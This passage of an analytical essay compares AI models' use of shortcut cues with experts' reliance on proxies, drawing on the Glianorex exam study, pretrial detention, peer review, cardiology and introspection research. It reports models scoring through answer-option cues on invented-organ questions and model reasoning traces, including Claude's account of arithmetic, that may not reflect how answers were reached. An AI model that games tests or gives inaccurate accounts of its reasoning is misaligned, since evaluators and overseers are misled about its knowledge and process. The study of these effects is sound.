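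Downing (2005) measured the combined effect in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, using four basic science examinations taken by first- and second-year medical students. Three raters who hadn't seen the students' results classified each question as standard or flawed. Between 36 and 65 percent of the questions on each examination were flawed. On average, the flawed questions were as hard as the standard ones on one examination and up to 15 percentage points harder on the others. Across the four examinations, 646 students would have passed on the standard questions alone and 575 on the flawed ones alone.

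So some students who would otherwise have passed failed because questions were poorly written. The pass rate was 35 percentage points lower for the flawed questions on one examination, but one point higher on another. Individual flaws may still have helped some students, because a net loss can include gains that are outweighed by larger losses.

A flaw thus counts as an artifact here only if it predicts the answer. A confusing question adds error without offering a shortcut. Researchers who want to know whether a model exploits badly written questions need to separate the flaws that point to the right option from those that obscure it. If they only compare the model's scores on good and bad questions, gains from the first kind of flaw may cancel out losses from the second, and the model may appear unaffected by either.

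### An examination about an organ that doesn't exist

While the SAT experiments withheld the passage, *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of a fictional organ, the Glianorex, so that no one could know the material beforehand. A physician invented the organ and wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used their own textbook to write multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, with four options and one correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 264 questions and Claude wrote 224, and the models also translated them into French.

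Fourteen models then answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8 percent. Two physicians who had taken at least part of the licensing examination in the previous five years answered 100 of the English questions, and each scored 27 percent. Random guessing on 100 such questions would produce a score between about 17 and 33 percent 95 percent of the time, so the physicians' results look like guessing. The physicians agreed that they were guessing. They said that the questions were full of invented terms and often asked for facts about them, and that their medical training gave them little to go on.

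To see where the models' success came from, Griot and colleagues ran further tests with another model, DeepSeek-V3. It answered 70.1 percent of the questions correctly. When the researchers deleted the questions and showed it only the four options, it chose the right one 46.5 percent of the time. Guessing would yield 25 percent on average, so the model kept almost half of its advantage over chance without seeing the questions. The options must have contained cues, but length was apparently not one of them, because the options the model chose were not reliably longer or shorter than the others.

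The model's written reasoning gives some hints about the rest. Sometimes the model invented facts about the Glianorex, which usually led to a wrong answer. Sometimes it assumed that an imaginary autoimmune disease would behave like real ones. It also sometimes discussed examination technique explicitly. In one case it noted that highly specific answers are often correct if the others are generic, and in another it preferred an option because that option looked the most "constructed", the way examiners construct a correct answer.

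Students would recognise this advice, but the reasoning traces may not describe how the model reached its answers. It could evidently find most of the right options without writing about strategy, since asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 70.3 percent, and its answers with and without the reasoning mostly agreed.

Some of the advantage may come from sensible reasoning rather than bad habits. One of the published questions describes a man in hospital with mood swings and tremors. He works night shifts, exercises little, eats mostly processed food and often drinks alcohol, and an invented disease runs in his family. The correct option includes an exercise plan, a supplement, no alcohol and help with his daily rhythm. One of the wrong options proposes surgery. A sensible person can see that the correct option deals with each of the man's problems, without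 knowing anything about the organ. The students who reconstructed a missing passage used similar reasoning. This inference bypasses the textbook knowledge that the question was supposed to test, but similar reasoning might well help a real patient.

### Did questions written by models favour models?

Griot and colleagues knew that language models might recognise each other's writing. They used two question writers to check that the results didn't depend on a single writer, shuffled the order of the options, and had people inspect samples. Their detailed results allow a partial test of whether the models did recognise each other's writing.

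| English questions | Accuracy on GPT-4 Turbo's questions | Accuracy on Claude's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 72% | 73% |
| Average of all fourteen models | 67% | 64% |

GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on its own questions than on Claude's in English, and equally well on both in French. It should have done best on its own questions if it did well by recognising its own style. No Claude model took the test, so the reverse comparison can't be made. *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models (2024)*, an earlier version of the study in which GPT-4 wrote all the questions, found an average of about 67 percent, so adding a second writer changed little.

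This is good evidence that a model has no advantage on its own questions, but much weaker evidence that language models have no shared advantage on questions written by any of them. Models learn from similar text and may associate similar wording with right answers. When a model writes a question, it bases the correct option on a textbook passage but makes up the three wrong ones. That difference could leave traces in the wording that another model detects and a person doesn't. A model wrote every question in the study, so there are no human-written questions for comparison.

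Griot and colleagues think it unlikely that such biases fully explain the gap, and they point to the physicians' low scores. This argument is weak because if the questions contained cues that only language models can use, we would expect the models to do well and the physicians badly, which is what happened. The physicians' high ratings of the questions don't support it either, since the rating scale concerned the quality of the English. A better test would have physicians write questions about the same organ, or replace the wrong options with ones written by people, and see whether the models' scores fell. Griot and colleagues suggest testing models on real medical findings published after the models' training ended.

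Training on examinations may also teach a rather narrow skill. Meerkat, a medical model trained entirely on multiple-choice questions, scored 66 percent on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions, compared with 59 percent for the general model it was built from. On the French versions it fell behind, scoring 49 percent to the general model's 56. A second medical model, whose training also included textbooks and general text, beat the same general model in both languages. These models are now old, and their exact scores matter less than the pattern.

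### Shortcuts that people and models do not share

The SAT students exploited the wording of an examination, so the Glianorex study doesn't show that people can't do so. But the students had familiar words to work with, and they could use several questions to reconstruct one passage. The physicians faced invented vocabulary and seem to have given up on working out the answers. The study also tested only two physicians, so we don't know the best that people could do. Students trained in examination technique, or paid for each right answer, might have scored well above 27 percent.

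Even so, the results show a risk in judging models by comparison with experts. Someone who saw the scores but didn't know the organ was imaginary might think the models knew far more medicine than the physicians. On ordinary medical questions, where the physicians would also score well, the models' use of extra cues would be harder to detect, and any points gained that way would be attributed to knowledge. Griot and colleagues found that models with higher scores on real licensing questions also tended to do better on the Glianorex (*R*² = 0.60). Part of the licensing score may therefore come from examination technique, though generally capable models may simply do better on both.

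The parity standard leads to different conclusions in these cases. If champions and models both recognise India by the blur, a defender of parity can excuse the model, as long as it doesn't rely on the blur more than the champions do. The same defence fails in the physicians' case, because the physicians did not benefit from whatever cues the models were using.

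## Expert use of proxies in medicine, courts and peer review

GeoGuessr players learn the right answer after every round, and examiners have it before the examination starts, but many professionals never learn it. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial can't find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Studies of professionals therefore have to distinguish what predicts the expert's decision from what predicts the right answer.

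### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

Suppose a doctor scans every patient who arrives by ambulance, although these patients are no more likely than others to have the disease the scan is meant to detect. Suppose the doctor also ignores a blood value that predicts the disease well. A model trained to reproduce this doctor's decisions would learn to use ambulance arrival, because it predicts the decisions even though it doesn't predict the disease, and to ignore the blood value.

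In a well-known series of experiments, Tsay (2013) played people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. The experiments measured only what predicts the judges' decision. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reports that professional musicians who watched silent video picked the winner 47.0 percent of the time, compared with the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Those who only heard the music did worse than chance, and those who had both sound and video did no better than chance. People with little experience of classical music showed the same pattern.

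These experiments don't establish that juries judge musicians by how they look, although Tsay told a reporter for WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013) that the judges had "heavily overweighted" visual information. The "right" answer in the experiments was the jury's own verdict, and nobody measured independently who had played best. If the best players also tend to move most expressively, a jury that listened with its eyes closed might have chosen the same winners. The jury also heard whole performances, not six seconds of each.

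Even if juries do rely on what they see, they may be right to. Tsay argues that visible passion and involvement are part of a high-quality performance. If so, they would be legitimate evidence in a competition for concert soloists, but only a proxy if the jury is supposed to judge the sound alone. Whether juries are right to use them depends on the purpose of the competition, which the experiments can't settle.

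Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) reproduced it with Tsay's clips but not with others. Vogt and colleagues found it in violin competitions, using clips they had matched for musical content and camera angle.

| Experiment | Sound only | Silent video | Both | Chance |
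|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, 103 professional musicians | 25.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips of winners and runners-up | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 50% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winners and players eliminated earlier | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% | 50% |
| Vogt and colleagues, violin semi-finals | 35.1% | 50.5% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

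When the difference in quality was larger, Mehr and colleagues' participants needed the sound to find the winner. This fits a suggestion in The Conversation that looks may matter mainly when the choice is hard. However, in a follow-up by Tsay comparing leading orchestras with regional and university ones, people again did better with silent video (64.3 percent) than with sound (53.0 percent). In Vogt and colleagues' study, violin and viola players did better than others with sound alone, so musical training may matter more than Tsay's results suggested.

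### Faces and pretrial detention

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied 51,751 arrests in one North Carolina county between 2017 and 2020. They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the arrest photograph alone, and tested it on 9,604 cases left out of the training data.

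Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the network 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan measured how well a defendant's photograph predicts judges' detention decisions by the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen detained defendant higher than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5. The photograph alone gave 0.625, and a model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender gave 0.780, so the photograph alone achieved about 45 percent of the fuller model's gain over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). The photograph explained about 3 percent of the variation in the judges' decisions, or about 27 percent of the 11 percent that the fuller model explained.

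Judges might still be using appearance as a proxy for risk, and using it correctly. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked this with a calculation based on three relationships:

- When the photograph score rises by one unit, the detention rate rises by 0.696.
- When a separate prediction of rearrest risk rises by one unit, the detention rate rises by 0.610.
- Among released defendants, when the photograph score rises by one unit, the rearrest rate rises by 0.613.

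If judges responded to faces only because faces indicate risk, the last figure would be 0.696/0.610, or about 1.14. It is a little over half that. The average photograph scores of the top and bottom quarters differ by about 0.2, so risk alone would explain the judges' behaviour if rearrest rates in these groups differed by about 23 percentage points. The relationship among released defendants implies a difference of about 13 points.

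The photograph therefore predicts rearrest, but not strongly enough to justify how strongly it predicts detention. Even the part that seems justified is doubtful, because rearrest depends on whom the police choose to arrest, and the police, who see the same faces, may be influenced by them.

The calculation also leaves out the 23 percent of defendants whom judges detained, since nobody knows what they would have done if released. To bring the overall figure up to 1.14, the relationship between faces and risk would have to be almost five times as strong among detained defendants as among released ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan find this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, had also modelled judges' decisions and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as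 if it were signal.

Appearance is thus a proxy at best, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that using it could be objectionable even if it predicted risk well. The study's main weakness is that no judge decided the same case with two different faces. The study used photographs in place of what judges saw in court. Judges also heard from police and lawyers, and dishevelled defendants may have differed from tidy ones in ways missing from the data. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly altered photographs to make people look more or less well-groomed. Participants, who were not judges but played the part of one, were more likely to detain the less well-groomed versions.

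### Changing the cue and keeping the case

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty with an artifact-removed test, and in *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran one on peer review. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42, had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, and no draft was online for reviewers to find.

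The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Since the manuscript was the same, the 43-percentage-point gap in rejections must come from the names or chance. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's content higher, including on whether the data supported its conclusions. Huber and colleagues doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, because he wouldn't learn who they were. They suggest a halo effect, in which people who think well of someone assume that the person's other qualities and work are good too.

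An author's fame is a proxy for the quality of a paper. Somebody with a hundred papers and time to read five might sensibly start with the authors they know. A reviewer has much less reason to rely on fame, because the journal has sent them the manuscript to judge. But reviewers can't check every calculation, and an author's good record might be some evidence that the unchecked parts are sound. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured how the names changed the recommendations but had no independent measure of the paper's quality. We therefore don't know which group of reviewers judged the paper most accurately.

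The experiment also used only one paper, one journal and one pair of names. A Nobel laureate is an extreme case of fame, and reviewers may have inferred other differences from the names, such as nationality. The gap might also be smaller in normal practice, because reviewers who agreed to read the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript.

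Birthdays make it possible to compare how doctors treat nearly identical patients whose ages in years differ. Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, studied American patients who entered hospital with a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Because bypass surgery is a major operation, doctors may hesitate to recommend it to someone who seems old. But a patient aged 79 years and 50 weeks is hardly different from one aged 80 years and two weeks, and the guidelines don't recommend less surgery at 80.

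Surgeons operated on 308 of the 4,426 patients who arrived before their 80th birthday (7.0 percent) and on 265 of the 5,036 who arrived after it (5.3 percent). The researchers found no such drop at the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd or 83rd birthdays. Ageing or birthdays in general are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, which suggests that doctors see patients "in their 80s" as a different group.

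Age is legitimate evidence about the risks of surgery. Its first digit is a crude proxy for age that works reasonably well for comparing a patient of 72 with one of 88 but is almost useless for comparing two patients born a few weeks apart. The line falls at 80 only because we count in tens, so the sudden drop at this age comes from something very like an artifact.

The consequences for patients are less clear. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 17.7 percent of patients who arrived before the birthday died within 30 days, compared with 19.8 percent of those who arrived after. The missing operations would not fully explain this gap even if each would have saved a life, because only 1.7 more patients in a hundred went without surgery while 2.1 more in a hundred died. The gap may be due to chance, since the margin of error is wide, or other treatment may have changed too. The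 study did not check whether patients who missed surgery received stents (small tubes that hold an artery open) instead, and the difference in deaths had faded after a year, according to a news report by Emery in Physician's Weekly.

The groups may also have differed in some other way. They were similar in health and background, but the second had 14 percent more patients, which is more than chance would normally produce. Olenski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out such differences.

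### Good evidence with too much weight

Experts can also make mistakes with a cue that is neither an artifact nor a proxy. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery, using records of 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model to predict, from the records available when a patient arrived, whether a test would find a blockage that needed treatment.

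The doctors tested too many patients at low risk and too few at high risk. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6 percent of untested patients died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when this risk is above 2 percent.

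Mullainathan and Obermeyer had the same difficulty as researchers who study judges, because untested patients have no test results. They dealt with it by looking at what happened to patients afterwards and by comparing hospital shifts that tested at different rates. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year. Low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra testing.

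To find out which cues had misled the doctors, the researchers calculated each patient's risk twice, once from everything in the records and once from the symptoms alone. They then fitted an equation of this form:

testing = *a* + *b* × (risk from all the data) + *c* × (risk from symptoms alone)

If doctors gave symptoms the right weight, *c* would be zero, because the risk from all the data already takes symptoms into account. A positive *c* means doctors test patients with worrying symptoms more often than their overall risk justifies. The researchers found that *c* was clearly positive for doctors' decisions. When they fitted the same equation to the test results, symptoms added nothing once the overall risk was known.

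Chest pain was the clearest case. Doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients who complained of it than other patients with the same predicted risk, although they tested only 2.9 percent of all patients. Doctors should use chest pain as evidence, but the researchers think they overrate it because it is the textbook symptom of a heart attack. Chest pain already raises a patient's true risk because it is much more common in heart attacks than in other conditions, and doctors seem to raise their estimate again because the patient resembles a typical heart attack case.

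Doctors also used too little of the available information. The version of the model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors weighted most of the 49 fairly well.

The analysis of symptoms is weaker evidence than the finding that doctors made mistakes. Doctors can see things the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks, and patients with chest pain may differ from others in these ways. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. The main results also come from a single hospital, though the researchers found both too much and too little testing in a national sample of 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans.

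These errors are a problem for the parity standard even though the doctors relied on legitimate evidence. A model that copied the doctors would cite chest pain, and a cardiologist who read its explanation would probably approve. Someone would have to compare the model's decisions with patients' outcomes to discover that it gave chest pain too much weight.

### The case for using context

Radiologists usually want to know why the patient came, and with good reason. A radiologist who knows that a patient fell on one wrist and that it hurts near the thumb can look there for a faint crack that might otherwise escape notice. These findings might suggest showing experts only the evidence their task strictly requires, but radiologists would then see only the image and lose this useful context.

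*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, reviews 21 studies. In many of them, the same people read the same images twice, weeks or months apart, once with clinical information and once without. Several of the studies found that the information helped. Readers diagnosed subtle fractures more accurately when they knew where the symptoms were, and a tentative diagnosis helped them find complex abnormalities in the chest, but not simple nodules. Another study of chest X-rays found no significant difference in accuracy, although readers took an average of 6.5 seconds longer when they had the patient's history.

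Experienced radiologists may need clinical context less than trainees do. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a small study of cancer imaging, context helped the one trainee more than the two experienced readers. With only three readers, the difference might just reflect those individuals rather than their experience.

Whether a patient's history is part of the intended signal depends on who will use the report. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of some disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The history and the image each triple the odds, bringing them to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. If the radiologist reports this combined figure, the referring doctor may assume that it comes from the image alone and add the history again. The doctor would then have counted good evidence twice and would believe the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A hospital can avoid this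 if its doctors agree on whether the report covers the image alone or everything known about the patient.

The study of emergency doctors also gives good evidence that they use context. If the model's predictions had been right for every untested patient at high risk, testing them would have found about ten times as many blockages as the doctors' own tests did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. For some of these patients they also had the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the doctors had seen but the main model had not used. When they added it, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of these patients. In many cases where the doctors seemed to ignore a risk, they had probably seen good evidence that it was lower, so a researcher who counted every disagreement with the model as a mistake would have blamed them for using better information.

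Experts may also use context well without being able to explain which cues they rely on. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure, examined when such intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the environment must contain regular connections between cues and outcomes, and that the expert must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

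By this standard, the professionals described above work in rather poor conditions for learning. Judges get no feedback on the defendants they detain. An emergency doctor may never hear that a patient sent home had a heart attack a week later. Doctors do seem to learn something, since the more experienced ones in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data matched tests to patients' risk more closely, although other differences between the doctors could explain this.

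But Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern whether an intuition will be accurate, not whether it rests on the intended signal. GeoGuessr's camera blur meets both, so players can develop fast, accurate intuitions based on an artifact.

### How common is reliance on proxies?

The studies give good evidence that some professionals rely on proxies in some settings, but we can't turn their results into a general rate. They measure different things, so averaging their figures would be meaningless. The names in the peer-review experiment changed the share of rejections by 43 percentage points, while the 80th birthday changed the treatment of about one patient in sixty. Researchers also chose these cases because they suspected that a particular cue affected decisions, so the cases are probably not typical.

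Results vary even within peer review. Controlled experiments are rare, partly because journals don't normally allow simultaneous submission of the same paper. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that existing experiments often cover a single journal or conference and can reach incompatible conclusions. A study of how researchers review abstracts found, as its title puts it, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*. That may be because reviewers are more impressed by a Nobel laureate than by a good university, or because abstracts leave less room for a halo effect than whole papers do.

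To estimate how often a profession relies on proxies, researchers would need a random sample of its decisions and the right answer for each. They would also need to test many cues in each decision, including cues they had no reason to suspect. Without such a study, a developer can't excuse a model's shortcut just by pointing out that experts take shortcuts too.

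## Whether experts can say which cues they use

The emergency doctors who gave chest pain too much weight might have said so if asked. If experts generally know which cues they rely on, their explanations can serve as the standard for a model's, which is how *GeoRC* uses the explanations of GeoGuessr champions. If experts often don't know, a model that gives the same explanation may have learned to repeat a mistake. To find out, researchers need a way to identify an expert's cues without relying on the expert's own account.

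### The lens model

The usual method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose *lens model* treats judgment as a view of the world through a set of imperfect cues. Suppose researchers want to know how a doctor estimates patients' risk of a heart attack. They record the cues for many patients, such as symptoms and blood values, along with the doctor's estimates and what later happened. Then they use regression to find the weights with which the cues best predict the estimates, and separately the weights with which they best predict the truth:

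doctor's estimate = *b*₁ × cue 1 + *b*₂ × cue 2 + … + remainder

true outcome = *a*₁ × cue 1 + *a*₂ × cue 2 + … + remainder

The lens equation splits the doctor's accuracy into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged each term over 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments in all.

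| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Correlation between a person's judgments and the truth | 0.55 |
| *R*ₑ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.79 |
| *R*ₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments, which shows how consistently the person applies the same weights | 0.80 |
| *G* | Correlation between the predictions of the two equations, which shows how well the person's weights match the best ones | 0.81 |
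| *C* | Correlation between the two remainders, which is positive if the person uses helpful information that the equations miss | 0.05 |

Suppose the only recorded cues are symptoms and one blood value. The two are unrelated, and every quantity has a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are 0.3 for symptoms and 0.4 for the blood value, but the doctor gives symptoms a weight of 0.8 and ignores the blood value. Because the cues are unrelated, each *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so *R*ₑ is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and *R*ₛ is 0.8. The match *G* is (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. If *C* is zero, the doctor's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

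If the doctor also notices how ill patients look, which nobody recorded, *C* might be 0.2. The second half of the equation then adds 0.2 × 0.87 × 0.6, or about 0.10, which raises accuracy to 0.34. An equally consistent doctor who weighted the two cues in the ratio 3 to 4 would reach 0.40 without this extra information.

If the first doctor says that symptoms and the blood value count equally, the regression shows that this is wrong, and nobody has to judge how convincing the claim sounds. But the method doesn't distinguish artifacts from intended signals. In a set of GeoGuessr pictures, the camera blur would have a large weight in the equation for the truth, so a player who relied on it would get a high *G*.

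The averages in the table come from a working paper. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its figures may differ a little. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are.

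Experts did not match the best weights better than novices. Their *G* averaged 0.68, compared with 0.83 for novices, though the experts' tasks were also less predictable. After adjusting for differences like this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that expertise had no effect on how well people matched the best weights but made them more consistent, so experts may apply the wrong weights more consistently than novices. Experts also had a higher *C* (0.17 compared with 0.03), which suggests that they used information the researchers had not recorded, or combined the cues in ways that a weighted sum does not capture.

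### Reasons that merely sound right

In the best-known experiment from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

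Nisbett and Bellows ran another experiment to test when people's reports are right. Women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

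| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants correctly identified what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but people who had read nothing did so just as well. For the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by observing how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause is also an obvious one.

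This evidence has weaknesses. Each correlation rests on only five points, one per detail. Critics who reanalysed the experiment concluded that participants did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a critical review, argues that poor tests of awareness have led researchers to exaggerate how much we decide unconsciously.

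But if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, experts will tend to cite the intended signal whether or not they used it, and to leave out artifacts they did use. This is because the signal is nearly always a plausible reason for an answer, while an artifact such as a hospital's stamp is not a plausible reason to diagnose pneumonia. GeoGuessr players can easily report using camera blur because their guides teach it as a good reason for a guess.

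### Doctors' stated and inferred weights

Professionals who have learned explicit rules seem somewhat better at reporting which cues they use. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies that compared the weights people said they used with weights inferred from their decisions. Most of the studies were of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all found some agreement too. Nisbett and Wilson suspect the experts were remembering their training. They suggest also asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts the stockbroker's own decisions as well as their account of their own weights does, their account shows no special self-knowledge.

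In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), researchers recorded which information 30 family doctors looked up when deciding whether to prescribe. They also asked the doctors how much each piece had influenced them, and inferred its actual influence from their decisions. The doctors' ratings corresponded to what they had looked up, but not to what had affected their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors may know what they pay attention to. A doctor who always checks a patient's age but prescribes the same drug regardless could sincerely say that age mattered.

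A mismatch can also come from the researchers' methods. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions of a judgment, one from statistics and one from the person's own description, and either can be wrong. Suppose a doctor prescribes only when blood pressure and cholesterol are both high. A weighted sum describes this rule badly, and the doctor can't express it by dividing 100 points among the cues. If two cues usually rise and fall together, very different weights may also predict the doctor's decisions about equally well.

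People may know more about their own judgment policies than they can put into words. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, note that people can often recognise their own policy among other people's. Recognising a policy is easier than describing it, because someone who knows only that they never consider price can rule out every policy that gives price a large weight.

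In a separate part of the study of family doctors, 32 of them tried to pick out their own policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those inferred from their prescribing. Even accurate recognition would be of limited use for training a model, because a doctor who recognises their general policy may still not know what decided a particular case.

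### When thinking aloud is reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply to Nisbett and Wilson that many of these failures come from asking people for information they never had. They argue that people can report what they are paying attention to, because they hold it briefly in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 mentally will at some point have the intermediate result 315 in mind and can report it. Someone who adds 3 and 4 just remembers the answer, so to explain how they worked it out they would have to invent the steps, much as Claude did when it described carrying the 1.

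Reports are therefore most reliable when people say what they are thinking as they work, or immediately afterwards. They are less reliable when researchers ask why people did something, how they generally do it, or what they would have done in other circumstances. Such questions invite people to theorise, since a shopper who saw the stockings in one order, for example, can't remember how they would have chosen if the order had been different.

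People can report their thoughts very accurately when they think aloud. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, which Ericsson and Simon cite, people placed the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Thinking aloud may slow people down slightly, but it shouldn't change how they solve a problem. Having to explain themselves can change it, because it makes them consider things they would otherwise have ignored.

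Experts, however, have much less to report. With practice, a task becomes automatic, and its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. Recognising a familiar pattern may take a tenth of a second or less and leaves no intermediate steps to report. Chess grandmasters who think aloud often leave out whatever led them straight to a move. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a think-aloud record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

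YouTubers who talk while they play GeoGuessr come fairly close to the method Ericsson and Simon recommend. Their commentary is therefore decent evidence that they noticed the cues they mention, but weak evidence that they ignored other cues. This closely resembles the argument that a model's trace can reveal the reasoning behind a hard task but may omit an easy shortcut.

### Do people act on the reasons they give?

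In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters argues that even a false explanation might earn some trust if the person who gave it then tried to act on it. This is a reply to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give a reason, others expect them to stick to it and criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then accepts another with even less will be asked to explain. So people tend to act on the reasons they have given, and a reason that was false for one decision can become true of later ones.

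Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and another explains it. Suppose the first program uses someone's ethnicity to predict that they will reoffend, but the second attributes the prediction to their age. The explanation does not change the first program, which will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness". Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When they chose again later, they picked the face they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment on political opinions, and the changed opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons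 for them.

These experiments show that people stick to choices they have defended. Peters's argument also requires that people begin to decide by the reasons they gave. Someone who said they liked a face for its smile might choose it again because it now looks familiar, rather than for its smile.

Peters also argues that the reasons people give must usually be reliable, because we seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. But we rarely see enough of each other's decisions to notice inconsistencies. Researchers needed thousands of arrest records to show how well defendants' faces predicted detention. Peters's argument should work best in fields like medicine, where colleagues check one another, yet the family doctors' stated influences didn't match their decisions. Stating those influences might still have changed what the doctors did later.

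A lens-model study could test this. Researchers could infer the weights a hundred doctors give to cues, ask half of them to explain their decisions to colleagues, and infer everyone's weights again from the next hundred cases. If Peters is right, the inferred weights of the doctors who gave explanations should move closer to the weights they stated.

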